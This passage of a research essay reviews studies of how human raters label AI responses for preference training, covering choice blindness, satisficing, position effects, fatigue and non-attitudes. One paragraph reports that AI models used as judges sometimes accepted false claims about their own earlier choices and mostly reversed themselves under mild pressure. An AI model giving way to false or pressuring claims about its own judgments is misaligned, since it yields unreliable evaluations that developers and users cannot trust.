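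A small example in *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits the same idea. Seven people compared two responses, and all said that one was hedged with more caveats and the other was more direct, but they split two to five over which was better overall. Their views on the two qualities evidently didn't follow from their overall verdicts. However, caveats and directness are easy to see in a text, which left little room for a halo effect, and a single case chosen as an illustration can't show how common such independence is.

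Judging particular qualities can also influence the overall score. Hosking and colleagues asked the error group for an overall score after its checks, and almost every type of error correlated more strongly with that score than with the scores from raters who had never seen the list. Attribute substitution allows for this, because a quality comes to mind more easily once a question has drawn attention to it, so a rater who has just looked for errors can weigh them more easily.

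### Do raters know what swayed them?

Chen and colleagues' data contain some evidence that people are aware of their own taste for length, even though the survey never mentioned length. Participants could comment freely after each conversation, and text-matching rules identified comments asking for shorter or longer responses. Participants who asked for shorter responses more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation in requests. The link held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations.

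These people were partly aware of how they rate, which fits an ordinary taste better than an unnoticed substitution. However, the evidence covers a minority of participants. The rules detected requests for shorter responses from 7% and for longer ones from 24%, and probably missed about four in five such requests. Someone can also know that she likes detail without knowing that it affects how she judges the facts.

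Asking raters for their reasons wouldn't reveal whether they had answered an easier question without noticing. The reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices followed the qualities they perceived (a coefficient of 0.55 for the matching quality) and barely reflected measured length (0.026). A rater who thinks she chose a response because it was factual will say so, whether its facts or its length gave her that impression.

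Wu tested self-knowledge more aggressively. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of short responses from the HH-RLHF dataset, with the sides randomized. For half of the pairs, the page after the choice showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 pairs, that page showed the response the rater had just rejected. The response had no A or B label, and the other response was no longer visible.

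Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%), and 11 of the 50 raters made all 18 objections. Psychologists call the failure to notice such swaps "choice blindness". The raters missed 91% of the swaps, close to the 87% missed in the original experiments, in which people chose between photographs of faces. When other researchers reversed people's answers to moral questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

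Wu then had language models classify all 200 justifications without information about which swaps the raters had detected, and checked the results by hand. A second round with three models moved 13 justifications to a different category.

| Category | Justifications | What the rater wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 (9.0%) | The mistake: this was not the response she had selected |
| Recall | 69 (34.5%) | The response she had really chosen, which was no longer on the screen |
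| Accepted | 42 (21.0%) | The swapped response, as if she had chosen it |
| Generic | 71 (35.5%) | Nothing specific to either response |

In one case from the accepted category, a rater read two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

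But only a fifth of the justifications clearly defend a choice that the rater never made. The recall category is larger, and raters in it described what they had read and preferred, perhaps without looking closely at the new page. It is reasonable not to reread a text that you believe you read a moment ago. The generic category contains comments such as "Good response. I like it", which a person might write to get to the next pair. Satisficing would explain many of these at least as well as substitution does.

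The 9% is also a minimum for how many people noticed something odd. In a questionnaire after the task, 40% of the raters showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the manipulation although they had never objected to it. They may have taken it for a software fault, or thought that complaining would put their pay at risk. In ordinary rating work, the software records the response the rater clicked. Wu argues that it doesn't matter to developers whether a silent rater noticed, because the label is corrupted either way, but this assumes that the software records the swapped response as her choice.

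The experiment reveals little about attribute substitution, because the swap came after the choice. A rater may carefully pick the more accurate response and still miss the swap on the next page, or pick the longer response without thinking about accuracy and catch every swap because she remembers her choices. Many of the choices may also have been too close to remember well, since the raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A researcher has to vary the cues before the choice to learn which one drives it.

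Wu's result undermines the written justifications that projects such as NVIDIA's collect, which developers might otherwise rely on as evidence. If raters can write 42 plausible justifications for responses they rejected, a justification that mentions accuracy is weak evidence that accuracy decided the label. Wu acknowledges that ordinary rating differs from the experiment in ways that could matter, because professional software often keeps both responses on the screen.

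Wu ran a version of the test on fifteen AI models, since some developers might hope to avoid these problems by using AI judges. After a model had chosen a response and explained why, the experimenter calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The original choice was still in the conversation, so catching the error mostly required rereading it. When Wu removed the explanation, four models accepted the false claim much more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure had a larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. These results are not evidence of how human raters judge.

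### Has anyone run the two-group test?

None of these studies ran the full two-group test from the Tom W. study on preference raters, though other studies may have. In PRISM, the same people gave the scores, the perceptions and the reasons, so their answers may match because they remembered their earlier ones. Wu changed what raters saw only after they had chosen.

Hosking and colleagues came closest to testing this, since they had one group mark errors and another rate assertiveness, and they made tone and accuracy conflict. They found that raters marked fewer errors in responses that the assertiveness group found more assertive. But the error group answered yes or no while the assertiveness group used a five-point scale, and almost nobody marked any errors, which leaves little variation to compare. The correlation of 0.68 concerns overall quality, and accuracy was only one part of that.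 The raters also scored each response separately, whereas most preference labels come from choosing between two.

A full version would be inexpensive. Researchers could collect a hundred pairs in which the more hesitant response is more accurate, with experts confirming the facts. One group of raters would choose the more accurate response in each pair, and another would choose the one that sounds more confident. If the accuracy group picked the confident, less accurate response in most pairs, its choices would be much the same as the confidence group's. With one label per pair, the estimate would be good to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish a group that mostly follows tone from one that is mostly right. To find out whether the raters were saving effort, the researchers would need a third group to judge accuracy on the same pairs, with a bonus for every correct answer.

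## Do raters save effort the way survey respondents do?

Satisficing is easier to look for than substitution because it should change raters' behavior as well as their answers. A rater saving effort may read less, answer faster, favor the response she reads first, or repeat one answer late in a session. Few preference datasets record enough to check this. The standard ones do not log response times, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), and Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025) describes speeding and straightlining as under-explored in labeling research. The best evidence on preference raters is a single study that tracked their reading. The other evidence comes from counts of how often each side wins in preference datasets and from studies of people who labeled tweets, translations and other short texts.

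### What raters read and what they skip

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected labels for 1,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, the dataset Wu also used, with three raters for each pair. They recruited 300 people online and paid each one $3 to complete a tutorial and label ten pairs. Raters saw a prompt and two responses as blurred text and moved the mouse over the text to reveal a few words at a time. The software logged how long the pointer stayed on each word. Psychologists have found that this kind of mouse tracking gives results close to those of eye-tracking. Raters chose the more helpful response and then picked a reason from a short list.

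On average, raters skipped 21.7 words of the response they rejected and 15.6 words of the one they chose, or roughly 16% and 11% of an average response of about 136 words. They rarely skipped anything at the beginning but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in the rejected response. De Langis and colleagues conclude that raters often make up their minds before they finish reading.

The study counted a word as read if the rater's pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt. Nobody would reach 100%, because readers normally pass over words like "a" and "the", so these figures make the raters look less thorough than they were.

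Raters did more than the minimum in 54% of trials, going back to the prompt or a response after moving on. In 38.4% of trials they returned to the response they eventually chose, in 25.4% to the rejected one, and in 26.1% to the prompt. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last, perhaps as a final check. A rater who checks only her favorite is more likely to find reasons to keep it than to drop it, but a rater who wanted to finish quickly wouldn't check at all.

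Raters seem to have spent less than a second on one of the three sections in at least a few percent of trials. Reading the prompt and then each response takes two moves, and going back takes at least one more. If raters had visited all three sections in every trial and gone back in 54% of trials, they would have averaged at least 2.54 moves, but they averaged 2.47. This assumes that both figures count visits in the same way. Not all of these short visits were careless, since some prompts were only four words long.

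The study probably understates the worst satisficing. De Langis and colleagues dropped the 1.9% of trials in which raters read less than a tenth of the words, which would include the clearest cases of strong satisficing, along with accidental clicks. They also left out the longest tenth of the texts. The prompt and two responses together averaged 356 words, about a third of what NVIDIA's raters read for a typical pair, and ten pairs is a short session. But uncovering text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, and some pilot participants complained about this. The extra work may have made raters skip more.

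### Why slower reading goes with disagreement

De Langis and colleagues found only modest agreement between raters (0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Raters who agreed read faster than those who disagreed, at 315 milliseconds per word compared with 338, which is the opposite of what we would expect if haste were the main cause of disagreement. Raters who disagreed also moved between sections slightly more (2.56 moves compared with 2.42) and more often went back and forth between the two responses, but raters who agreed were more likely to return to a section at all.

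The likeliest reason is that some pairs are hard to decide. Psychologists often describe a choice as a process in which evidence builds up, with some noise, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. This is the drift-diffusion model. Let *v* be how strongly the evidence favors the better response, and *a* how much evidence the rater wants before she decides. With the noise set to 1, the probability that she picks the better response and her average decision time are

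$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\,\tanh(av)$$

A close pair lowers *v*, and satisficing lowers *a*. Some invented values show how the two differ, with time in arbitrary units:

| Case | *a* | *v* | Picks the better response | Two such raters agree | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, patient rater | 1 | 1 | 88% | 79% | 0.76 |
| Close pair, patient rater | 1 | 0.3 | 65% | 54% | 0.97 |
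| Clear pair, hurried rater | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.23 |

Close pairs and haste both reduce agreement, but close pairs also slow raters down. The mouse-tracking result therefore suggests that more of the disagreement came from close pairs than from haste. This fits laboratory findings that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes using this relationship to train reward models.

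The evidence is fairly weak, though. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that response times are noisy and depend on how fast a person works and how complex the task is. The link with preference strength is therefore most reliable within one rater's work on similar items, but De Langis and colleagues compared different raters on different texts. The gap they found was only 7%, and their tests treated comparisons as independent although each rater contributed ten trials. The average could also hide a few hurried raters, because their fast disagreements would partly cancel the slow disagreements of people who found a pair difficult. The model is also a loose fit, since raters spend most of their time reading rather than deciding.

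Another study found no link between speed and agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their first language, mostly in batches of 500. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply after speed had leveled off. Time per tweet was nearly the same whether or not the students agreed. They seem to have become faster through practice, but a tweet takes only seconds to read, and raters comparing two long responses could skip much more text.

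### Is it careless to stop early?

Raters who agreed and raters who disagreed had read about the same share of the words (58% and 57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. But raters can agree on a wrong answer, as they will in the tax example if they all stop reading before B's mistake.

Whether a rater can reasonably stop reading depends on what she has already found. If the first paragraph of a response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, nothing later in the response is likely to make it the better one. This would explain why raters skipped more of the response they rejected. But it doesn't justify skipping the end of the response they chose, where one mistake could reverse the verdict. If serious errors were spread evenly through responses, a rater who left the last 11% unread would miss about one in nine of them. She would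 miss more in texts like B, which build up to their conclusion.

It is also unclear whether a rater stops reading a response because she has already rejected it, or rejects it because she gave it less attention. Krosnick's satisficing respondent rejects options for lack of attention when she accepts the first one that seems good enough and barely looks at the others. If raters did this, the first response would have an advantage, but de Langis and colleagues found none.

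Reading everything doesn't guarantee a sensible label either. In one of the study's examples, a user asked what to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other rambled about mayonnaise and called it a weapon. According to the log, the rater dwelt on that claim and then chose the response anyway.

An experiment could separate careless stopping from reasonable stopping by placing the same serious error near the start of some otherwise correct responses and near the end of others. Raters who stop only when they find a fault would catch the error in either place, while those who stop once they are satisfied would miss the late one. The study by De Langis and colleagues included no such errors and no independent check on which response was better.

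### Does the first response have an advantage?

Satisficing predicts an advantage for the response read first, particularly on close pairs. The evidence from preference work mostly goes against this.

De Langis and colleagues randomized which response appeared on which side and found no significant preference for either side (p = 0.593). *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human raters with AI judges across several languages, repeated a random 10% of its pairs with the options swapped and found no particular bias toward A or B among the human raters. The nearly even split of the Compar:IA votes is weak evidence against such a bias.

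The exception is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which Response 2 won 41.6% of comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%, with the rest tied after several raters' labels were averaged. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or that the response raters saw later may have left a stronger impression.

The pattern of grades gives some support to the second explanation. Response 2's lead came mostly from slight preferences, where it won 18.5% of comparisons against 14.8%, a ratio of 1.25. Among firmer preferences, it led by only 23.1% to 21.7%, a ratio of 1.06. Suppose that the grades follow a bell curve and that stronger models had shifted the whole curve toward Response 2. The ratio at grade *x* would then be

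$$\frac{P(x)}{P(-x)} = e^{2\mu x/\sigma^2}$$

which increases with *x*. Using the dataset's mean of 0.065 and standard deviation of 1.72, the ratio would be about 1.04 for "slightly better", 1.09 for "better" and 1.14 for "much better". The actual ratios ran the other way, as one would expect if position mainly decided pairs that raters found nearly equal. This isn't conclusive. The grades only roughly follow a bell curve, and Response 2 also had the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% against 33.9%), although the raters who gave those scores had both responses in front of them.

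Even if the effect is real, it is small and favors the opposite response from the one satisficing predicts. Response 2 won 53% of comparisons with a winner, a log-odds lead of about 0.13. The invented satisficing rater in the label model had a position weight of 0.6 in favor of the first response. Krosnick does expect recency effects when people hear a list, and raters may similarly remember the second of two long texts better. But that explanation is about memory and would apply even to a rater who had read every word.

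*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people answering multiple-choice questions picked the first of four options 20.9% of the time when the order of the options was randomized, less than the 25% expected by chance. On a set of hard science questions where the correct answer was always first, they picked it 38.2% of the time. The paper treats this as a possible position bias, but people who knew some of the answers would also pick the first option more often, so only the randomized questions can be used to test for position bias.

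The order of questions can matter even where the order of options doesn't. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether tweets were hate speech and whether they were offensive language. They marked 46.6% as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share marked as offensive language rose slightly when that question came second, from 33.8% to 35.4%. If people had put less effort into the second question and this had caused the drop in hate speech, the share marked as offensive should also have fallen.

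### What happens over a session?

In surveys, a drop in effort late in the questionnaire is among the best-supported signs of satisficing. Studies of labeling give conflicting results on whether effort drops in the same way, although a larger drop might be expected because rating sessions can last much longer.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined how much each judgment depended on the one before it. In their largest dataset, workers scored machine translations on a 100-point slider, in batches of 100. Mathur and colleagues fitted

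$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta$$

where $Y_{i,t}$ is worker *i*'s score for translation *t*, $G_t$ is the average score from good workers, and η is noise. If workers judged each translation only on its merits, β<sub>1</sub> would be zero. A positive value means that a high score for one translation raises the score of the next. Mathur and colleagues divided workers into good, moderate and rejected, using checks hidden in each batch, and then compared the three parts of a batch.

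| Workers | β<sub>1</sub>, first third | β<sub>1</sub>, middle third | β<sub>1</sub>, last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

The previous score influenced good and moderate workers less and less, which Mathur and colleagues attribute to learning how to use the scale. Fatigue should have increased its influence. Rejected workers were influenced much more throughout, and most in the last third, which is consistent with leaving the slider near its previous position to save effort. But the checks that defined the groups ran through the whole batch, so a worker who tired badly would often have been rejected. That makes good workers look more resistant to fatigue than workers in general.

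Workers don't always repeat answers too often. In two yes-or-no tasks, Mathur and colleagues found that good workers repeated their previous answer less often than the items warranted. People may expect the answers to alternate, or an item may look different in contrast to the one before. Beck describes a similar contrast effect, in which people judged tweets less hateful after seeing a more hateful one.

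Other studies do find a decline. In a 2024 experiment by Beck and colleagues, people marked tweets as hateful or offensive slightly less often as the task went on. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that people judging whether statements were true spent much longer on the first statements than on the last, and ran fewer web searches as they went on. Fewer searches look more like satisficing than faster answers do, because someone who stops looking things up has dropped the retrieval step. But the study also gives boredom and learning to judge more efficiently as possible explanations. *Minority Reports* (2025) finds that accuracy in labeling images varies with how long people have worked without a rest.

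Agreement fell most among the Setswana students, from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The largest single drop, from 82 to 64, came in the fifth batch, when their university had tests and assignment deadlines. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement depended most on how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. It was 98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 65 when they labeled it more than a day apart, and they worked further apart in later batches.

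Competing deadlines would reduce motivation, as Krosnick's theory requires. But three people who label the same tweet within a minute are probably working side by side. The students were supposed to work independently, but they may have talked, which could explain their almost perfect agreement. If so, the early batches look better than they were, and the decline is partly due to the students no longer working together.

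None of these studies followed preference raters through a long session, and the ten pairs in de Langis and colleagues' study were very unlikely to have tired anyone. The claim that raters choose worse at the two-hundredth pair than at the tenth is still only a plausible guess.

### Repeated answers

Non-differentiation needs several ratings on a shared scale, so it can't take its usual form when a rater picks one of two responses. The nearest equivalent is choosing the same side or grade many times in a row. Such runs are easy to count in any dataset that keeps the order of each rater's labels, but a long run doesn't necessarily mean the rater was careless.

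Abdulmumin and colleagues counted such runs. The average number of identical labels in a row rose from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and two of the three students showed a consistent increase. They regard this as a sign of labeling on autopilot. Runs also occur by chance, however. If the tweets are in random order and a share $p_k$ of them gets label *k*, the expected average run is

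$$L = \frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

The final dataset was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an expected run length of 1.62. The students' later runs were only slightly longer than that, and their early ones were shorter. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.85 even with perfectly careful labeling, so the rise could reflect a change in the tweets or in how readily the students chose "neutral". But runs of five or more became more common in the late batches, where agreement also fell, which gives the autopilot explanation somewhat more support.

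Where raters do score responses separately, identical scores may hide real preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters first scored each response on a five-point scale and then compared the two. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters jointly preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Similarly, rating a child's qualities showed less of what parents valued than ranking them did. But a five-point scale is coarse, so a careful rater can give two responses a 3 and still prefer one.

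### Avoiding extra work

The theory also predicts that raters who want to save effort will avoid answers that lead to more work, and labeling studies support this. In an experiment that Beck describes, people checking labels they believed an AI system had produced corrected fewer of them when reporting an error also required supplying the right value. Beck also cites a study in which workers who had completed 20 or more tasks were less likely than newer ones to write an optional explanation of their judgment.

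An experienced worker may know that the explanation won't affect her pay, so she may be making a sensible choice rather than losing interest. The first result is harder to dismiss, because the errors were the same and only the effort needed to report them changed. It also shows that satisficing can leave a label wrong even when the rater has noticed the mistake.

### Difficult items and less able workers

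*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) tried to trace low effort from workers to trained models, though the workers were writing rather than rating. The researchers asked 73 online workers to read short Wikipedia passages and write hard multiple-choice questions about them, and collected 1,225 questions. They then measured signs that workers were taking shortcuts, including little time, few keystrokes, short questions, text copied from the passage, and a habit of making the first option the correct one.

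They also gave workers versions of the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Among the 49 workers who took the tests, most signs of low effort correlated moderately with scores, and a measure combining the signs had the highest correlation. This only loosely supports Krosnick's claim about ability, because the test also measures how willing people are to check their answers, and someone who rushes through a writing job to get paid may rush through the puzzles too. The puzzles are also a standard example of attribute substitution, so the correlation doesn't favor one theory over the other.

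More of the low-effort workers' questions had no valid answer in the passage, and more could be answered by matching words. Malaviya and colleagues trained a model on questions from the third of workers with the highest combined measure, and it answered 83.4% of the other workers' questions correctly. A model trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers scored 86.9%. The gap was similar when they selected workers by time spent or by effort alone, but it almost vanished when they selected those who tended to put the correct option first, and it reversed slightly for those who repeated their own wording. We can't assume that low effort by raters would do the same damage, because writers can pass their habits on to a model through what they write, while raters only choose between texts that others have written.

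Malaviya and colleagues also tested what made low effort more likely, and these results count against the theory. Krosnick expects more satisficing when a task is harder, but neither longer passages nor passages with fewer names predicted low effort (correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.16, and none was significant). Low effort also didn't increase with the number of questions a worker had already written. The tests weren't very demanding, since passages had at most 250 words, workers could write no more than about 32 questions, and length is a rough measure of how hard it is to write a good question.

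Other measures of difficulty don't support the theory much either. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the students agreed only slightly less about the longest tweets (73) than about the shortest (77). De Langis and colleagues found that raters were no more likely to re-read when the two responses were similar in meaning. If slower reading marks the closer pairs, their raters spent more time on hard pairs, whereas satisficing raters would give up sooner. They may still have stopped before reaching a good answer.

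No study here measured how able the preference raters were or how well they knew the subject. For preference work specifically, the predictions fare as follows:

| Satisficing predicts that raters will | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leave parts of the responses unread | Supported | Raters skipped mostly the ends, and more of the rejected response |
| Label worse because of what they skip | Untested | Skipping was unrelated to agreement, but there was no check on accuracy |
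| Disagree more when they hurry | Contradicted, weakly | Raters who disagreed read more slowly |
| Favor the first response | Contradicted | Two datasets show no lean, and a third slightly favors the second response |
| Do worse late in a session | Untested | Labeling studies conflict, and none followed preference raters for long |
| Repeat the same answer more often | Untested | Runs of labels grew in a tweet study, but only a little beyond chance |
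| Take more shortcuts on hard pairs | Contradicted, weakly | Raters seemed to spend longer on close pairs |
| Take more shortcuts if less able | Untested | The supporting evidence comes from a writing task |
| Avoid answers that create extra work | Untested | People who checked existing labels did so |

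## Do some labels record no opinion at all?

Some labels may record no opinion at all. If two models answer "Hello" with polite greetings, a rater may not care which is better, but the form still requires a click. Attribute substitution and satisficing don't explain this case, because both assume that she could have reached a judgment if she had tried harder or noticed what she was doing.

### Answers that change at random

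In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans had given to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, the correlation between one interview and the next was so low that Ghafouri and colleagues describe the answers as essentially random. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Krosnick suggests that people give them to cooperate or to avoid appearing ignorant.

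If the respondents had simply changed their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, because changes of mind build up. On a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, they matched about equally well, as we would expect if some people held a fixed view and the rest answered at random each time. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that people may hold fairly stable views but report them unreliably because the questions are vague, which would also produce low correlations that don't fall further over time.

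The same ambiguity affects the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants favored the same response 68% of the time after three days. Suppose that they had a settled preference on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the others. They would agree with themselves

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

of the time. Now suppose that they had a mild preference on every pair and followed it 80% of the time. The rate would be $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, which is also 0.68. In one case they had no opinion on most pairs, and in the other they always had one.

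Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both, 52% of pairs would get the same answer all three times. After four rounds the figures would be 44% and 41%, and a researcher would need about 1,100 pairs to tell them apart. Both cases also leave out the possibility that a participant answers "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change.

These participants were judging answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, so they had more reason than most raters to hold real preferences. Even so, when they judged 29 pairs again after first saying "slightly better", their choices were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

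### No opinion, a new opinion, or a different question

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from two things easily confused with them. The first is a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists have shown that people may choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. The second is a settled opinion about a different question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer the same way every time.

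In the tax pair, a rater who has no idea which answer is more accurate, and no impression either way, has a non-attitude. A rater who has never considered whether detail makes an answer better, and decides on seeing B that it does, has constructed a preference. A rater who counts true statements has read "accurate" in her own way. Asking again under different conditions should affect them differently:

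| What the label records | Same pair, another day | Same question, new wording | Question with a definition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Changes at random | Changes at random | Changes at random |
| A preference constructed on the spot | Changes if other considerations come to mind | Shifts, often in the same direction for many raters | May shift |
| An opinion about a different question | Stays the same | Usually stays the same | Changes |
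| A settled opinion | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

In practice, a rater who starts with no opinion may substitute an easier judgment instead of choosing at random, because attribute substitution is most likely when the target attribute is hard to judge. If she has to choose between responses A and B, and B looks more thorough, she may choose B and then believe that she had an opinion. Other raters without an opinion may do the same, and their errors would then lean in the same direction instead of canceling out.

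### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for such cases in PRISM's 100-point slider scores. They collected 683 pairs of similar exchanges, each pair rated by the same participant, and in 136 pairs (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, and 44 of those came from the same model. In these 44 pairs the scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant said "Hello" to a model and gave the same friendly offer of help scores of 10, 50 and 100.

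They sorted the 44 cases into four groups:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about burying a geocache, a box hidden for a treasure-hunting game | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion or carelessness | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
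| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing that people who lead insurrections are not good | 63 and 85 |

The percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because every case was chosen for its large gap. The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They cite the classification of all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes as evidence for their scheme, but they had already assumed that greetings offer nothing to prefer, so the result was inevitable. The geocache case is also a doubtful non-attitude, because the answer was correct and a score of 15 looks more like a mistake than a lack of opinion.

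It is also unclear whether the participants changed their scores over time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from separate occasions. But after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model together, and the model could produce the same text twice. Several of the 44 prompts are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as thanks for some advice. A person is unlikely to type such a remark twice, word for word, and get the same reply both times, so in many of these cases the participant was probably rating two copies of one response together.

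If so, her opinion is very unlikely to have changed between the two scores. She may have scored one copy and ignored the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples that the researchers print include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. An untouched slider could reflect satisficing or the design of the screen.

Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's prompt drew identical responses, usually from two related models. The participant's scores for the copies differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different people rated an identical exchange, their scores spread over 35 points on average. The small gaps for the same person show that most people use the slider fairly precisely. But the copies were probably on the screen together, so the gaps don't show that people would give the same score a week later.

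Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM participant contradicted herself on 56% of similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% rate for all pairs together. An appendix gives a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, but for 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The larger set probably matches the prompts without matching the responses, and a careful rater should give different scores to different responses. The 56% may therefore be poor evidence of inconsistency.

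### Two wordings of the same request

For the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings and found seven. They judged that three of the pairs should get equal scores because the two prompts made the same request in different words or were both harmless.

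| Pair | Average score, first prompt | Average score, second prompt | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater gave the reactor prompts 100 and 0. The researchers treat large gaps like this as evidence of constructed preferences, because the raters seem to have responded to the wording. The averages support this explanation only for the reactor pair. Wording that makes a request sound more dangerous should raise the average score, and the first reactor prompt's average was 15 points higher than the second's. The two app prompts had nearly the same average, so the raters who gave them very different scores must have disagreed about which was worse. That looks more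 like unsteady answers than an effect of wording.

For the other four pairs, a single researcher decided which prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to a cat. Raters reversed the expected order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases, though Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might disagree with that order. They also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. Wording had a significant effect in one pair but not the other.

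### Could the raters just have been careless?

Satisficing could explain much of this inconsistency, since raters who click without reading will contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and type of content, which random carelessness would not explain.

Neither reply is convincing as it stands. The researchers present no results for raters who passed the checks, and passing one shows only that a person was attentive at that moment. In one of their examples of a measurement artifact, they infer that the rater hadn't read the response. Carelessness can also depend on content, because people are likely to be least attentive to the dullest items. Greetings and similar exchanges made up 18 of the 44 PRISM cases.

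The Goldman Sachs pair better supports their side. Suppose raters sometimes click at random, equally often on every prompt. On a pair where nearly everyone gives low scores, a random click lands more than 30 points from the other score about 64% of the time. About 4% of clicks would have to be random to produce large gaps for 5% of raters, the rate seen on that pair. The same rate of random clicking would produce large gaps for only 3% to 4% of raters on the app and reactor pairs, but the actual figures were 22% and 24%. Random clicking at a constant rate therefore can't explain most of the inconsistency.

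Krosnick expects more satisficing on harder questions, however, and rating a request about reactor controls takes far more thought than rating one about where a banker went to college. A rater who knows little about reactors may also have no real opinion on how dangerous the request is. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to pay some raters for consistent answers, or give them time to look things up, and see whether the large gaps disappear. Neither the money nor the time would help a rater who has no opinion and no way to form one.

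### Which raters count as consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher, so inconsistency seemed to make verdicts more lenient.

But the measure behind these figures has nothing to do with repeated answers. For each rater, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

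$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of her scores}}$$

On this measure, a low ratio counts as a sign of stable preferences. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from a harmless question to a dangerous request. A rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a variance of 800, while one who scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100 has a variance of 14. Unless the variances of their random groups differ by the same factor, the second rater will be rated more consistent, although she has barely distinguished between the prompts. Survey researchers would suspect her of non-differentiation.

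This could also explain why the "consistent" raters found more harm, since someone who gives every prompt on an alarming theme a high score will have both a low ratio and a high average. It also conflicts with how the researchers treated the cat prompts, where they expected a careful rater to score two requests on the same theme differently.

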